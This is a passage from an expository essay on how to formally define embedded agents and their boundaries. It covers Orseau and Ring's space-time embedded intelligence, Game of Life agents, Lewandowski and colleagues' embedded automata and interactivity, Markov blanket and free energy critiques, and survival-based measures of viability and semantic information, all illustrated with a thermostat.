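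A machine outside the world still computes the factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, and it may have unlimited power. In the last step, Orseau and Ring replace this factor with $\rho'(\pi'_t \mid h\pi_t)$, the probability that the environment itself arrives at $\pi'_t$ by running the agent's code. The equation then has two probabilities in a row, each for the environment changing the agent from one state to another. They merge the two and relabel the result:

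$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

The sequence $\pi_{<t}$ is the agent's successive states before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ adds the state at step $t$. $\Pi$ is the set of all possible states, $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains those of at most $\tilde l$ bits, and $\pi^*$ is the best initial state. There is no longer a limit on computing time, because the environment determines how fast the agent runs. The length limit applies only to $\pi_1$, and without it the best initial program might be infinitely long.

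*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) uses a game to show why it matters what computes the agent. A box contains ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or do a very demanding calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. But the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent runs too hot. Soares points out that Hutter's framework cannot express this game, because its environment receives only the agent's action and not the heat from choosing it. In Orseau and Ring's final equation, $\rho$ covers the agent's computation as well as its results, so it can include the heat.

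The equation can also represent the thermostat whose strip loses its bend next to a constantly running heater. If $\pi_t$ is the state of the strip and the heater, some values of $\pi_t$ include a ruined strip, and $\rho$ gives these values a higher probability after a long period of heat.

### The heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with John Conway's Game of Life. Its world is an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. Some patterns stay still, while others, such as gliders, travel across the grid.

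The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and $\pi_1$ specifies which of them are live. With a limit of 10,000 bits, the patch could be 100 cells wide. The cells around it may start in any state. Part of the patch is a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells. Each cell has three live neighbours, so the block lasts forever in empty surroundings. But if a glider puts a single live cell next to it, at least one cell of the block has four live neighbours and dies. The best initial patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average in the surroundings that $\rho$ makes likely. If the patch is large enough, it may need to learn about approaching gliders and find ways to avoid them. It could do this with no cells labelled as sensors or motors and no representation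 of its own utility.

The person who sets up the model still has to choose the utility, where the initial bits go and how many there may be. Orseau and Ring note that the utility could just as well be the number of live cells in the whole grid. That person must also decide what counts as the agent after the first step, because the boundary between the patch and its surroundings may quickly blur or vanish, and the heart may drift onto other cells. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest treating the later states $\pi_t$ as a window onto whatever part of the environment determines the utility. The window may cover the entire grid even though $\pi_1$ is limited to $\tilde l$ bits.

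For the thermostat, the choice of window determines which goals are possible. If the window covers only the strip and the heater, the utility can depend on the strip reading "warm", and a candle under the strip yields as much utility as a warm room. If the window also covers the room, the utility can depend directly on the room's temperature. The strip, the heater and the room behave the same way under both windows, so the physics doesn't determine which window to use.

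Orseau and Ring say that their framework allows formal discussion of what an agent is, where its boundary lies and what it means for an agent to die. It also lets one ask which environments would most probably have produced a set of bits that implements an intelligent agent, which one can't ask in the traditional framework. But to ask this, one must already have recognised those bits as an agent.

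### The designer's viewpoint

The $\arg\max$ in the final equation compares initial programs, and nothing inside the modelled world needs to make this comparison. Orseau and Ring say that the equation precisely represents the goal of people trying to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, only the processes that define the initial program make genuine choices, because the environment, which also includes the programmers, computes everything the agent does afterwards.

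Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant criticise this viewpoint in *Embedded World-Models*, part of a series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that the measure defines an agent's intelligence by imagining a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. An embedded agent can't leave the universe to work out how it should think. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for such agents, with foundations as strong as those Bayesian probability provides for agents outside their worlds.

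The criticism matters less to someone who only wants to compare programs before running them, since that person really is outside the program. But the comparison still requires a good $\rho$. Soares points out that $\rho$ must already describe the designers' beliefs about the world, so the equation is of little help in understanding how to form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring, who equate $\rho$ with the universe, agree that people have very little insight into it.

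The criticism is stronger when the designer is itself a program in the world. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that the equation also represents the goal of a self-improving agent that is choosing its next version. They imagine an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that it can safely wait, because its successor will either press the button or find a good argument that waiting is still safe. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. If the agent instead relies on a standard set of mathematical axioms, it can't prove that its successor's proofs are trustworthy, and it can't justify even some obviously safe changes to itself. Fallenstein and Soares find only partial solutions. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by computing every program's value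 from outside and selecting the program with the highest value, whether or not it can reason about itself.

To study these successors, Fallenstein and Soares put finite sets of actions and observations back into the model. They also include a probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down before the next step. After a breakdown, the agent no longer receives observations or chooses actions, and the model uses a single number for the expected utility of whatever follows.

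Wyeth and Hutter think the final equation probably captures every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. For instance, it doesn't assume that influences have to travel, so any bit in the world might affect any other at the next step. The equation therefore gives no way to pick out the events through which the rest of the world affects the agent.

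### Recovering inputs and outputs from locality

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, add an assumption about how influences travel and use it to define inputs. Their motive comes from *continual learning* research, where many people suspect that the world is always too big for an agent to learn completely, so the agent should never stop learning. Experimenters usually imitate a big world by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues want the limit to follow from the agent being part of the world.

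They describe the world as an *algorithmic Markov process* $(\Omega, \Xi, \mathbb{T})$, where $\Omega$ is the set of states and $\Xi$ is a countable set of locations. Each state $\omega$ puts a symbol from a finite list at every location, with all but finitely many of them blank. The function $\mathbb{T}$ turns each state into the next one and can be computed in time polynomial in the number of non-blank symbols. A Turing machine fits this description if the locations are the squares of its tape and the symbol under the head also records the machine's internal state.

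The process is *uniformly local* if the same rule determines the next symbol at every location from only the present symbols there and at a finite set of other locations. Lewandowski and colleagues call a world *universal-local* if it is uniformly local and can simulate any algorithm. Their example is the Game of Life, because each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, and other researchers have built a universal Turing machine inside it.

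In such a world, every finite region $F$ has a *boundary*, the set of locations whose symbols one needs to know, besides the region's own, to calculate what it will do next. For $k$ steps ahead, the boundary $b^k(F)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{T}|^k_F\big(\omega|_F,\ \omega|_{b^k(F)}\big) = \mathbb{T}^{(k)}(\omega)|_F,$$

where $\omega|_F$ is the part of the state inside $F$ and $\mathbb{T}^{(k)}$ applies $\mathbb{T}$ $k$ times. The left side calculates the region's future from the region and its boundary alone. The right side runs the whole world for $k$ steps and then looks at the region. The two agree for every state of the world, so anything beyond the boundary is irrelevant for $k$ steps.

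An *embedded automaton* consists of three sets of locations and two functions. The set $X$ holds its input, $Y$ its output and $\Theta$ its internal state. Both functions take the input and the current internal state; $u$ gives the next internal state and $\pi$ gives the output. Lewandowski and colleagues compare the inputs to observations, the outputs to actions, $u$ to a learning rule and $\pi$ to a policy.

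Their Proposition 2 says that if there is a horizon $k$ for which $b^k(\Theta) = X$, three things follow:

1. The world's own rule, applied $k$ times, carries out the automaton's updates, using only the internal state and what is on the boundary.
2. The automaton's environment is a partially observable Markov decision process.
3. The automaton acts on that environment as a policy with a memory.

The condition requires the automaton's input locations to be exactly the places from which the world can affect its internal state within $k$ steps. If it holds, the internal state can't change for any reason missing from the input. The rest of the world is then a POMDP because the whole state $\omega$ changes by a fixed rule, $\mathbb{T}$, that depends only on the current state. The automaton receives only the part of $\omega$ at $X$, and it affects later states through the symbols at $Y$.

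A POMDP usually has a reward, but Proposition 2 doesn't supply one. Lewandowski and colleagues say the input may contain an external reward but doesn't have to. The actions also need interpretation. A POMDP specifies what would follow from every action in every state. Here, though, the world's state already includes the symbols at $Y$, so only one action occurs in each state. To find out what another action would have led to, someone has to imagine overwriting those symbols and then apply $\mathbb{T}$.

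### A block of four cells

The two-by-two block is small enough to check by hand. Let $\Theta$ be its four cells, and consider one step of the Game of Life at a time. The only outside cells that can affect the block in one step are the 12 surrounding it, so they form its input $X$, which has $2^{12}$, or 4,096, possible values. The block has 16 possible internal states. Since all four cells touch the outside, their new states can also serve as the output.

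If all four cells of the block are live and the twelve surrounding cells are dead, the output is again four live cells. If a live cell appears diagonally next to one corner of the block, the cell at that corner has four live neighbours and dies, so the output is three live cells. The next states of the surrounding cells then depend on a block with three live cells instead of four, which is how the block's action affects the world.

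The glider that destroys the heart is therefore one of the block's observations. Likewise, the anvil that AIXI can't represent as damage to itself is an input here, $u$ gives the damaged internal state, and $\pi$ gives the outputs that a damaged block will produce. This treats injury and perception the same way, so a robot's observations would include knocks, heat and stray radiation as well as camera images.

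Suppose an engineer wants a narrower input and declares one of the twelve surrounding cells to be the block's sensor. The condition of Proposition 2 then fails, because the other eleven cells can also change the block. The engineer could try to build a larger structure that keeps those eleven cells dead, but without one, the proposition doesn't apply to the block and its sensor.

The observations also depend on the time step. If the automaton updates once every two steps of the Game of Life, its input is the state of the 32 cells within two cells of the block, which has more than four billion possible values. Both descriptions of the same four cells satisfy the condition. Lewandowski and colleagues allow for different time steps because the world may need several steps to simulate one step of the automaton. Their proposition requires only that some suitable $k$ exists, so whoever applies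 it must still choose one.

The set $\Theta$ also stays in one place. A glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so it soon leaves a fixed region drawn around it. Orseau and Ring can choose a utility that follows a drifting heart, but an embedded automaton is tied to its locations. Describing a moving agent would require either a region that covers its whole path or a rule for moving the region with it.

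### Interactivity in place of reward

With no reward in their model, Lewandowski and colleagues propose a quantity that depends only on what crosses the boundary. Let $b_t = (x_t, y_t)$ be the automaton's input and output at step $t$. Write $B_{\text{past}}$ for the list of these pairs up to now and $B_{\text{next}}$ for the list over the next $T$ steps. The automaton's *interactivity* over those $T$ steps is

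$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(B_{\text{next}}) - K(B_{\text{next}} \mid B_{\text{past}}).$$

$K$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string and halts. In the second term, the program may also use the automaton's past behaviour. Interactivity is therefore how many fewer bits it takes to describe the future when the past is available. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, but Lewandowski and colleagues use the universal environment itself as that machine, so they don't need an external one.

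An automaton that outputs 0 forever has almost no interactivity, because its future is easy to describe even without the past. One that outputs a series of coin tosses also has almost none, because its future is equally hard to describe with or without the past. If an automaton repeats a random string of 1,000 bits, describing the next 1,000 bits from scratch takes about 1,000 bits, but describing them from the last 1,000 takes only a short instruction to copy, so its interactivity is close to 1,000.

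The thermostat's interactivity stays low even though it is doing what its owner wants. Its future depends on draughts that earlier draughts don't predict, so its past is little help in predicting its future, beyond showing the general rule that connects the room and the heater. Interactivity therefore replaces reward as something to maximise, but it doesn't identify what a given machine is for. Lewandowski and colleagues offer it as a measure of a system's ability to keep adapting, a claim they call speculative and philosophical.

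They also prove that the highest interactivity an automaton can achieve grows with its capacity $C$:

$$\alpha C - O(1) \;<\; \max \mathbb{I}_T \;\le\; C + O(1), \qquad \alpha < 1,$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the automaton. For the lower bound, they describe an automaton that stores part of its history and uses the rest of its capacity to search through possible futures for the best next output. For the upper bound, they argue that an automaton can't generate behaviour more complex than its own capacity allows.

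That argument works for the outputs, but the behaviour also includes the inputs. Suppose a room's temperature follows an irregular timetable that repeats every 1,000 minutes, and a metal strip that can store only one bit copies it. After one full cycle, knowing the strip's past behaviour shortens the description of its next 1,000 minutes by about 1,000 bits, and the saving would be larger with a longer timetable. The upper bound also seems to require that the automaton controls its own inputs.

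### The experiment with linear and nonlinear networks

No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimate interactivity from prediction errors. They use a predictor $v$ with adjustable weights $W$ to estimate the discounted sum of future behaviour. Its error at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t(W) = b_t + \gamma\, v(b_t; W) - v(b_{t-1}; W),$$

which compares the prediction made one step earlier with what has happened since, plus the new prediction. They then run two copies of the predictor over the same stretch of behaviour. One keeps the weights $W_{t-1}$ that it started with, and the other goes on learning. The estimate is the difference between their squared errors:

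$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T \approx \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \Big( \delta_{t+k}^2(W_{t-1}) - \delta_{t+k}^2(W_{t+k-1}) \Big).$$

An agent can be scored by comparing two copies of a predictor of its behaviour, one that has stopped learning and one that continues. The agent scores well if the first copy predicts poorly and the second predicts well. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this score does worse if it stops learning. Part of this result follows from the definition, because if neither copy is learning, the two are identical and the score is zero.

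In the experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. The policy is a neural network that computes each action from the previous one. At every step, the experimenters use the policy to generate ten future actions and calculate how much better a learning predictor would do than a frozen one over those ten. They adjust the policy slightly to increase that difference, let it take one action, and update the real predictor once. The predictor is always linear, which means it multiplies its input by a table of numbers.

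They compared two kinds of policy with up to four layers. In a *deep nonlinear* network, a function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero between layers. A *deep linear* network has no such function, so apart from a final rescaling of the output, its layers together can compute only what a single layer could. The nonlinear network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing actions that followed a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow the wave briefly, but only a predictor that kept learning could follow it for longer. The linear network's interactivity rose slightly with width and much more with depth, and adding depth also made interactivity oscillate more.

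Extra depth doesn't let a linear network compute new functions, so Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the gain to the deeper network's ability to change its function more quickly. They also caution that unstable training could explain part of the nonlinear network's failure, because adjusting the policy means tracing each weight's effect through ten steps of a four-layer network, which is like training a 40-layer network. The linear predictor may also favour linear policies, since a policy earns nothing for a pattern that the predictor can't learn.

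The experiment concerns continual learning and doesn't test Proposition 2. The experimenters specified in advance that the agent would observe its last action, and they didn't use a grid of cells or a region with a boundary. Lewandowski and colleagues mention the Game of Life only to show that universal-local worlds exist, and they don't suggest programming an agent in it.

### Every region has a boundary

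Proposition 2 does part of what a reduction should do, because once someone has chosen a region and a time step, the world's rule of change determines the inputs and no one has to label them. But in the Game of Life, every finite group of cells has a boundary and satisfies the condition if one takes that boundary as the input, so even two cells far apart would count as one automaton.

Uniform locality makes it even harder to tell agents apart from other regions. A two-by-two patch of dead cells in an empty part of the grid has the same 4,096 possible inputs and 16 internal states as the heart. Since the same rule applies everywhere, its functions $u$ and $\pi$ are also the same. The two regions differ only in that the heart's cells start live and the patch's start dead. Similarly, a 100-by-100 patch containing an elaborate machine for avoiding gliders differs from an empty patch of the same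 size only in its starting pattern. Whatever makes one of them an agent must therefore depend on the pattern in the cells and what it goes on to do.

The thermostat isn't uniformly local, because its parts follow different rules, but one can still find the boundary of each group of parts by listing the outside influences that affect the group directly. With the draught as an outside influence, all seven groups have a boundary.

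| Region chosen as the automaton | Its input |
|---|---|
| strip | room |
| heater | strip |
| room | heater, draught |
| strip and heater | room |
| room and strip | heater, draught |
| room and heater | strip, draught |
| room, strip and heater | draught |

The table is consistent with the earlier descriptions of the thermostat, but it also includes a room-and-heater agent that observes a metal strip, which few people would think to propose. The construction does not rank the seven agents.

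Ranking regions by their interactivity, which Lewandowski and colleagues don't propose, would put the strip in the room with the timetable above a working thermostat. Interactivity also can't distinguish the two sides of an interface. If two systems exchange signals only with each other, each one's inputs are the other's outputs, so their records of behaviour are the same except that the two columns are swapped. Swapping the columns changes the length of the shortest program by at most a small constant, so the two systems have almost the same interactivity.

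## Finding the boundary by statistical independence

In the Game of Life, the same rule governs a working machine and an empty patch of grid, but statistical dependence might distinguish them because it reflects what the cells do. One approach to the detection problem is therefore to look for a group of variables that depends on everything else only through a thin layer.

Such a layer is a *Markov blanket*, an idea the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about networks of uncertain causes. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm example. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it hasn't gone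 off.

The blanket of "John phones" consists of the alarm and the tinnitus. Once the owner knows the state of both, learning about burglars, cats or Gloria doesn't change the probability that John will phone. The blanket of "movement" consists of its causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the alarm's other cause (the power surge). The surge belongs there because, if the alarm is sounding, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

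In general, let $\mu$ stand for the variables inside the blanket, $b$ for the blanket and $\psi$ for everything outside. The blanket makes the inside and the outside independent:

$$p(\psi, \mu \mid b) = p(\psi \mid b)\; p(\mu \mid b).$$

### Sensory and active variables

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* treats Markov blankets as the boundaries of living things. Its central claim is that any system with such a boundary behaves as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings. The literature divides the blanket into sensory variables $s$ and active variables $a$.

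Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, identify two different conditions that this literature has used to define a blanket. The *wiring condition* limits which variables can influence each other directly. Apart from random noise, the rates of change must have the form

$$\dot\psi = f_\psi(\psi, s, a), \quad \dot s = f_s(\psi, s, a), \quad \dot a = f_a(s, a, \mu), \quad \dot\mu = f_\mu(s, a, \mu).$$

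The *independence condition* concerns $p^*$, the probability of finding the system in each state once it has settled into its long-run behaviour:

$$p^*(\psi, \mu \mid s, a) = p^*(\psi \mid s, a)\; p^*(\mu \mid s, a).$$

Under the wiring condition, an observation is the value of a boundary variable that the inside can't influence directly, and an action is the value of a boundary variable that the outside can't influence directly.

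Beck and Ramstead (2025) note in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that the blanket's statistics also determine a policy, which is the probability of each action given the past observations. The same statistics determine the probability of each observation given the past actions, which is the environment's "policy". Swapping $\mu$ with $\psi$ and $a$ with $s$ leaves both conditions unchanged, so a blanket doesn't show which side is the agent. Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type if their blankets have the same statistics over time, and they accept that this makes an object's type depend on its environment. For example, a thermostat would change type if its owner moved it to a draughtier house.

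Friston illustrated the idea in 2013 with a simulated "primordial soup" of interacting particles. He recorded which particles were exerting electrochemical forces on which, and took the eight most densely connected ones as the inside. To find the blanket, he traced their causes, their effects and the other causes of those effects. He classed a blanket particle as sensory if an external particle affected it, and as active otherwise. The result looks like a cell with a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the forces were mostly short-range. They also point out that Friston left out the mechanical forces between particles, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a very different network.

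### Searching unlabelled recordings

An observer of an unfamiliar system may have only a table of numbers recorded over time, with no record of what influences what. One way to look for agents in such a table uses *mutual information*, written $I(X;Y)$, which is the average number of bits that knowing $X$ saves in describing $Y$. The search has five steps:

1. Discard the variables that hardly ever change.
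2. Calculate the mutual information between the remaining variables and use it to group them into $N$ clusters.
3. Test each cluster for the blanket condition. Given the cluster's present state, its internal variables at the next step should share almost no information with the outside variables at the next step:

$$I(\mu_{t+1};\, \psi_{t+1} \mid \mu_t, s_t, a_t) \le \varepsilon.$$

4. If the test fails, reduce $N$ and return to step 2.
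5. Label each cluster's variables as sensory, active or internal, and everything else as external.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for some statistical dependence between inside and outside that real boundaries don't block. Someone has to choose $\varepsilon$, the variables to record, and the cut-off for discarding inactive variables.

In simulations of simple controllers in a shared environment, the search merges agents that share resources or otherwise interact. If two machines draw on one battery, what the first uses now affects what the second can do next, so their futures aren't independent and the strict condition fails. This seriously limits the method's use for studying agents that trade, compete or cooperate.

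Agents that never interact can also end up in one cluster. For example, solar panels in different places that respond to sunlight in the same way form a single cluster, which passes the blanket test. The search needs many samples even for simple agents, and it tends to mislabel variables that rarely change. An unrecorded common cause can also hide the boundary between two agents. Since step 4 always makes the clusters fewer and larger, the search can end with one cluster that contains everything and passes the test automatically because nothing is outside it.

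### The thermostat

The room, the strip and the heater are copies of one another except for the names of their states. Each pair has 0.92 bits of mutual information, so step 2 provides no basis for grouping the strip with the heater rather than the room.

The independence condition doesn't determine a boundary either. At any one moment, the state of the strip, the room or the heater fixes the states of the other two. The strip therefore screens off the room from the heater, as an engineer might expect, but the room also screens off the strip from the heater, and the heater screens off the strip from the room. A variable is guaranteed to have a single smallest blanket if every combination of values is possible, but this guarantee doesn't apply to the thermostat, because six of its eight combinations never occur.

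The test in step 3, applied one minute ahead, also gives the same result for every division. After a cold minute, the next is certain to be warm, so the inside and outside share no information. After a warm minute, the draught determines what happens next and every part reflects the result, so the inside and outside share one bit. Two minutes in three are warm, so the average is 2/3 of a bit for every division. The test therefore rejects all the divisions if the tolerance is below 2/3 of a bit and accepts them all if it is higher.

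The wiring condition works much better if someone supplies the wiring and adds the draught to the list of variables. The draught affects the room, the room affects the strip, the strip affects the heater, and the heater affects the room. The inside and outside can't affect each other directly, so one must be the draught and the other must be the strip, the heater or both. The heater is ruled out because both sides would then affect the room directly, which the condition also forbids. This leaves the draught on one side, the strip on the other, and the room and heater as the boundary, but the condition doesn't determine which side is the inside.

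| Variable | Role | Role in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| strip | internal | external |
| heater | active | sensory |
| room | sensory | active |
| draught | external | internal |

The strip (the internal variable) and the heater (the active variable) together form the agent that the engineer declared. It observes "cold" or "warm", and its actions are "on" and "off", with no labels supplied. With the roles reversed, the draught is the agent, which senses the heater and acts by changing the room's temperature.

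This result depends on the wiring, which nobody can work out from the recordings because they are three perfect copies. If the modeller leaves out the draught, no division meets the condition, because every remaining pair of parts has a direct link.

### Why wiring and independence come apart

Biehl and colleagues prove that neither condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has a single variable in each position:

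$$\dot\psi = -\psi - \tfrac{2}{3}(s + a), \quad \dot s = -s - \tfrac{2}{3}(\psi + a), \quad \dot a = -a - \tfrac{2}{3}(s + \mu), \quad \dot\mu = -\mu - \tfrac{2}{3}(s + a),$$

with random noise added to each. These equations satisfy the wiring condition, because $\mu$ is missing from the first two and $\psi$ from the last two. But for someone who knows the present values of $s$ and $a$, a correlation of about 0.15 remains between $\psi$ and $\mu$. Earlier values of $s$ and $a$ influenced both sides, and the present values don't fully reveal what the earlier ones were.

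Some versions of the theory also rule out *solenoidal* coupling across the blanket. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates among equally probable states instead of moving towards more probable ones. Biehl and colleagues show that this assumption, together with the wiring condition, prevents the sensory variables from directly affecting the inside and the active variables from directly affecting the outside. The variables then form a chain, $\psi - s - a - \mu$, and it is doubtful that the names "sensory" for $s$ and "active" for $a$ still fit.

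Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems with weak couplings and found that the independence condition and the limits on solenoidal flow hold only for a very narrow range of parameters. To meet these requirements, a system needs a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things. Aguilera and colleagues expect more complicated systems to meet them no more often, since stronger or nonlinear couplings would link the inside and outside more closely.

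In reply, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that Aguilera and colleagues found an ambiguity in the equations, but argue that they misinterpret surprisal and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the derivations he discusses largely correct but not fatal. He concedes that the state-based version is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version about whole paths would apply much more widely. Beck and Ramstead use such a version, in which the subscript $\tau$ marks a variable's whole history:

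$$p(\psi_\tau, \mu_\tau \mid b_\tau) = p(\psi_\tau \mid b_\tau)\; p(\mu_\tau \mid b_\tau).$$

Someone who knows the blanket's whole history can treat it as a known force acting separately on each side. This removes the correlation in the counterexample, because the earlier values of $s$ and $a$ are now known. The method works whenever the wiring condition holds in its four-part form. But Beck and Ramstead state the wiring more loosely and let a single boundary variable respond to both sides. Independence can then fail, because knowing an effect makes its causes dependent on each other. The power surge belongs in the blanket of "movement" for the same reason.

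### Boundaries that move

If a blanket only has to screen off the paths inside it from those outside, far too many blankets exist. Beck and Ramstead note that in a grid where cells affect only their neighbours, every cell has a blanket at every moment, whatever the cells are doing. Much of the literature has narrowed the choice by requiring a boundary to always consist of the same elements. This requirement excludes flames, which move through their fuel, and organisms, which exchange matter with their surroundings, but it still admits an arbitrary stretch of fuse.

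Beck and Ramstead allow boundaries to move and choose between them by simplicity. The best division is the one that gives the simplest description of how the whole system changes. Their algorithm summarises the environment, the boundary and the object with a few numbers each, and multiplies these summaries by a matrix to predict the next step:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_{\psi\psi} & A_{\psi b} & 0 \\ A_{b\psi} & A_{bb} & A_{b\mu} \\ 0 & A_{\mu b} & A_{\mu\mu} \end{pmatrix}.$$

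Because of the zeros, the environment and the object can't influence each other directly. At each moment, every small element of the system has a label (environment, boundary or object) that determines which summary its measurements reflect. An element can't change from environment to object without first being part of the boundary.

The algorithm must infer both the labels and the summaries. It estimates the labels from its current summaries, re-estimates the summaries from the new labels, adjusts the matrix and the other parameters, and repeats. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which improves with closeness of fit and worsens with complexity.

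They tried it on four simulated systems. One was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks out the ball at the other. An older method for static blankets, based on the forces between the balls, always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with balls joining the boundary briefly during a collision. In its second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, the ball swinging on one side was the object, and the ball swinging on the other was the environment. Both solutions match ways that people see the toy, but they put different balls in the environment.

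The fuse is a better test of a moving boundary. The algorithm received the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along simulated fuses, for 200 different flames. It usually labelled the flame as the object, the front and back of the reaction zone as its boundary, and the burned and unburned fuse as the environment. The object's summary followed the release of heat, and the environment's summary followed the flame's position. Some runs labelled the burned part as the object, but they scored worse.

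In the other two systems, the "objects" were partly stages in time. In the *Lorenz attractor*, a single point loops around one of two regions and occasionally crosses to the other. The algorithm labelled the point as object in one region, environment in the other and boundary during the crossing. In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The same membrane therefore counted as two objects at different stages of its growth.

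The experiments show that an algorithm can find moving boundaries without anyone labelling the parts, but not that it can find agents. The algorithm assigns the same kind of boundary to a flame as it would to an animal, and it doesn't separate sensory from active variables. The modeller still chooses the measurements, the maximum number of objects and the size of the summaries. Beck and Ramstead caution that this version is unreliable for prediction, partly because it treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise.

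### Boundaries in the model and in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating a blanket as part of the system under study. They compare blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help a reader but don't exist on the mountain. They distinguish a *Pearl blanket*, a feature of a model that statisticians use to identify which variables matter for an inference, from a *Friston blanket*, which is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its world. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics doesn't support claims about Friston blankets, which need further philosophical premises.

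The thermostat example supports their objection, because adding the draught to the model creates a boundary even though nothing in the house has changed. Beck and Ramstead largely accept the point. They say that a blanket merely indicates one possible way to divide a system, and that their labels are useful for prediction and needn't have metaphysical significance.

Among the published responses, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) replaces the sharp distinction between the two readings with a continuum. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) is more critical than Bruineberg and colleagues, and argues that Friston blankets wouldn't serve their claimed purpose even if one accepted them. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because a thinker needs a representation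 of its own boundary to work out what its actions cause.

### A boundary without a goal

Two systems can have the same kind of blanket and pursue opposite goals, because neither the wiring condition nor the independence condition involves preferences. To account for preferences, the free energy principle uses *surprise*, $-\log p^*(b)$, which is large when the boundary is in a state it rarely occupies. A system that keeps its surprise low stays in its usual states, so these states take the place of a goal.

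The room with the working thermostat is warm two-thirds of the time. A warm room has a surprise of 0.58 bits and a cold one 1.58 bits, so warmth appears to be the thermostat's goal. But if the heater sticks in the "off" position, the room eventually becomes cold and stays that way. Cold then has a surprise of zero, and the average surprise falls from 0.92 bits to zero. By this measure, the broken thermostat's goal is a cold room, and it is more successful than the working one.

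Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that the literature treats "things minimise surprise" as a tautology. Their own method aims to reduce the observer's surprise, and a good label is one that makes the system easier to predict. A permanently cold room is very easy to predict, so calling this a failure requires a standard other than the system's usual behaviour, such as the conditions the system must maintain to survive, or a reward inferred from how the system behaved before it broke.

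## Physical quantities in place of observation and reward

If we judge a thermostat by its own usual behaviour, it succeeds even when its heater is stuck in the "off" position. Survival is a different standard, and it applies even to things that nobody designed. A bacterium that can't tell where the sugar is will starve, whatever states it usually occupies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use survival to define physical quantities that replace reward and observation. They replace reward with *viability*, a number that measures the extent to which a system still exists at some later time, and observation with *semantic information*, the information about its surroundings that a system needs to stay viable.

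### Scrambling what a system knows

The method starts from a division of the world into a system $X$ and an environment $Y$, a timescale $\tau$, and a probability $p(x_0, y_0)$ for each pair of starting states. Viability is the negative of the system's entropy at time $\tau$:

$$V(p_{X_\tau}) = \sum_{x_\tau} p(x_\tau) \log_2 p(x_\tau).$$

Negative entropy is zero, its highest value, when the system is certain to be in one state, and it falls as probability spreads over more states. The atoms of a living cell can form a cell in far fewer ways than they can form something else, so a cell that stays alive keeps its entropy low.

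The system and its environment usually have some mutual information at the start. To find out whether it matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert run the same dynamics again from a scrambled start, in which each side has the same probabilities as before but the two are independent:

$$p(x_0, y_0) \;\to\; p(x_0)\,p(y_0), \qquad \Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat p^{\,\text{full}}_{X_\tau}).$$

The difference $\Delta V$ is the *value of information*. It is close to zero for rocks, because moving them between fields doesn't make them crumble noticeably faster over a year. It is also low for a hurricane, which would be much the same an hour after being moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air. It is higher for birds that remember where they have hidden food, because they will often starve if someone moves them to a random part of the forest.

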